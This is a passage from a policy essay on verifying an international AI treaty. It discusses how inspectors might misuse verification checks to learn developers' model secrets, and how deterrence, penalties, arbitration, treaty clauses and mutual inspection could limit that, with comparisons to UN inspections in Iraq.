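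The environment should also hide which check failed. It could report once a month, at a fixed time, only whether all of that month's checks finished. A device that could stop at most one report a year would then have 13 possible signals, one for each month and one for no fault, and could send at most 3.7 bits that year.

An investigation must also avoid mistaking innocent faults for cheating, since a cosmic ray can cause the same mismatch, as Cankaya notes. Cryptographers have faced the same problem in designing systems that can prove who cheated. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) requires that a party that merely stops or fails not count as a cheat, and that nobody be able to fabricate proof against an honest party. The parties to a treaty should therefore test the equipment together beforehand to learn how often each kind of innocent fault occurs.

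### Does the risk of getting caught deter inspectors?

The MIRI design relies on both sides wanting to avoid getting caught breaking the agreed procedure. It follows a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a covert party may break the procedure but can be deterred by the risk of getting caught and penalised. This model falls between two older assumptions. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) summarises them: a semi-honest party follows the procedure but tries to learn as much as possible from what it sees, and a malicious party may break the procedure in any way.

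In Cankaya's summary, cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of getting caught, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) suggests that catching one deviation in ten could be enough in many political and business settings. The cost would then have to be more than ten times the gain. A long search is riskier than a single question. If each of eight checks has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the inspector, the chance that at least one does is 57 per cent.

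The model suits a developer who hides a training run better than an inspector who probes, because the developer has to break the agreed procedure. An inspector who runs a permitted check for the wrong reason is what cryptographers call semi-honest. It follows the procedure, so looking for broken rules won't expose it.

Even when reviewers notice a search, they may not be able to prove it. The log records every question, but the inspector can say that an odd threshold was a typing error or a test of the counting software. Suppose reviewers notice 90 per cent of searches, and a neutral panel accepts an innocent explanation for four out of five of those. Only 18 per cent of searches then lead to a penalty, so the penalty must be more than 5.6 times the gain from a search to deter the inspector. The inspector can also improve its odds by rehearsing on a copy of the verification system and using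 only the methods that work.

*PRETTINESS* (2026), which describes a system for managing users' attributes, assumes that a reputable operator won't cheat if others could prove the cheating to an outside judge. A treaty can make such proof possible by basing violations on the check itself rather than the inspector's motive. If the treaty forbids any threshold that isn't in its annex, the signed log is enough to prove a violation. This doesn't work for questions to a language model, because the inspector needs some freedom over the wording and the panel would have to guess at the inspector's intentions.

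The penalty must also reflect how long a secret stays useful. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) proves a condition for deterring groups that collude to leak a secret. The penalty must be at least as large as the discounted value of the secret from the time of the leak onwards:

penalty ≥ v(t) + δ × v(t + 1) + δ² × v(t + 2) + …

Here v(t) is what the secret is worth in period t, and δ is how much a gain one period later counts compared with the same gain now. The condition must hold for every time at which the group could leak the secret. If an architecture is worth the same amount each month for two years and δ is 0.98, the penalty has to equal about 19 months' benefit. If only 18 per cent of searches lead to a penalty, the penalty has to equal about 107 months' benefit. A model's width loses its value as a secret when the developer replaces the model, but a training method may stay useful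 for several generations.

Probably no one could impose such a penalty on a powerful state. The Security Council could replace UNSCOM after the reports about Iraq, but the United States could have vetoed any resolution against itself. Two rival states would have no higher authority over them, so each would have to rely on its own responses.

### Choosing a response

Suppose an inspector requests a program that tests whether a model's width is at most 8,192. The inspector explains that the developer may have submitted the log of a smaller model than the one it trained. The suspicion is reasonable, but two compliant models with different widths could get different verdicts.

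The developer should start by objecting to the program before it runs. Objecting takes little effort and prevents the leak completely, provided that the developer bases the objection on the program's text and not on the model's actual width. But an objection leaves the inspector's suspicion unanswered, so the developer should also offer substitute evidence, such as a program that compares the hash of the weights in use with the final hash in the log. Every honest developer would pass this check, and it addresses the stated concern. An inspector who rejects it without giving a reason probably wanted the width. Acceptance is only weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest inspector might accept to avoid suspicion.

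If the two sides can't agree on a substitute, they can go to arbitration. Amorim's panel suggested a commission that would consider Iraq's complaints about inspections and meet at least every three months. Arbitrators for an AI treaty would need only the treaty, the program and the log, so they wouldn't have to see any secrets. Three months is slow, but the committed records can still be checked later. Finding arbitrators whom both governments trust is the harder problem.

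Suspension is the strongest response and the easiest to abuse, because a developer who has broken the treaty gains most from stopping inspections. The right to suspend should therefore cover only the disputed program or the inspector's right to request extra programs, and the agreed compute check should continue. Iraq's bans, by contrast, stopped all inspections and then all monitoring.

### When refusing looks like hiding something

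An honest developer can look guilty for refusing a check, even when the check is unfair. If violators refuse unfair checks more often than honest developers do, each refusal raises suspicion. Objections during treaty talks can reveal secrets in a similar way.

Each honest developer therefore has a reason to answer an unfair check, to avoid suspicion. But every developer who answers makes the next refusal look worse, until even those with valuable secrets feel they have to answer. The model clause could prevent this by taking away the choice:

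> 11. No party may answer, even voluntarily, a check that could give two compliant models different verdicts. Refusing such a check is not evidence of a violation.

The treaty can't control what an inspector privately believes, but under this rule a refusal is not evidence about the developer who makes it. The parties would need an exception for any check the treaty requires, such as a check for a second threshold that triggers closer inspection.

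Iraq's experience shows how hard it is to regain inspectors' trust. UNMOVIC recounts that Iraq gave false information in the early years and destroyed weapons without supervision, so it later had almost no way to convince inspectors that nothing remained. Iraq complained that inspectors would always want more. Some of its objections to inspections at sensitive sites appeared legitimate, but its record of deception made them hard to believe. UNMOVIC recommends giving inspectors as specific a mandate as possible and warns that asking a state to prove a negative leads to "unending inspections".

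An honest AI developer is in a better position, because it can refuse the width check and still pass the compute check using records it committed to before the dispute. This option helps only if the network taps captured all its training.

### When each side inspects the other

Two states that inspect each other can agree to run any extra program on both sides' models. Iraq didn't have this option because it couldn't inspect the countries whose inspectors it suspected. Under such an agreement, an inspector who asks about a model's width would have to reveal the width of a model from their own country. Each side would also more readily believe that the other had an honest reason to refuse a check, since it might want to refuse the same check itself.

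This works best when both sides have secrets of similar value. Suppose the leading state's architecture is worth 10 units to its rival, the rival's is worth 2 units to the leader, and each side loses whatever the other gains. If both reveal their architectures, the rival gains 8 units overall. A trailing state may therefore propose intrusive checks and accept the same checks in return.

Retaliation can easily go too far. If each state answers a suspected probe with one of its own, a single hardware fault mistaken for a probe could start a series of real ones that expose both states' secrets. If they suspend inspections instead, both lose the ability to detect violations. Mutual inspection rights didn't stop Russia from suspending its participation in New START in 2023.

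A fixed penalty would be safer. If arbitrators confirm that an inspector has probed for secrets, the inspector could lose its two extra requests for the following year, while the other side gains no right to probe in return. A wrong decision would then do limited harm, because the agreed checks would continue. But losing two requests matters little compared with gaining a valuable training method, so this penalty would deter only inspectors who had little to gain.
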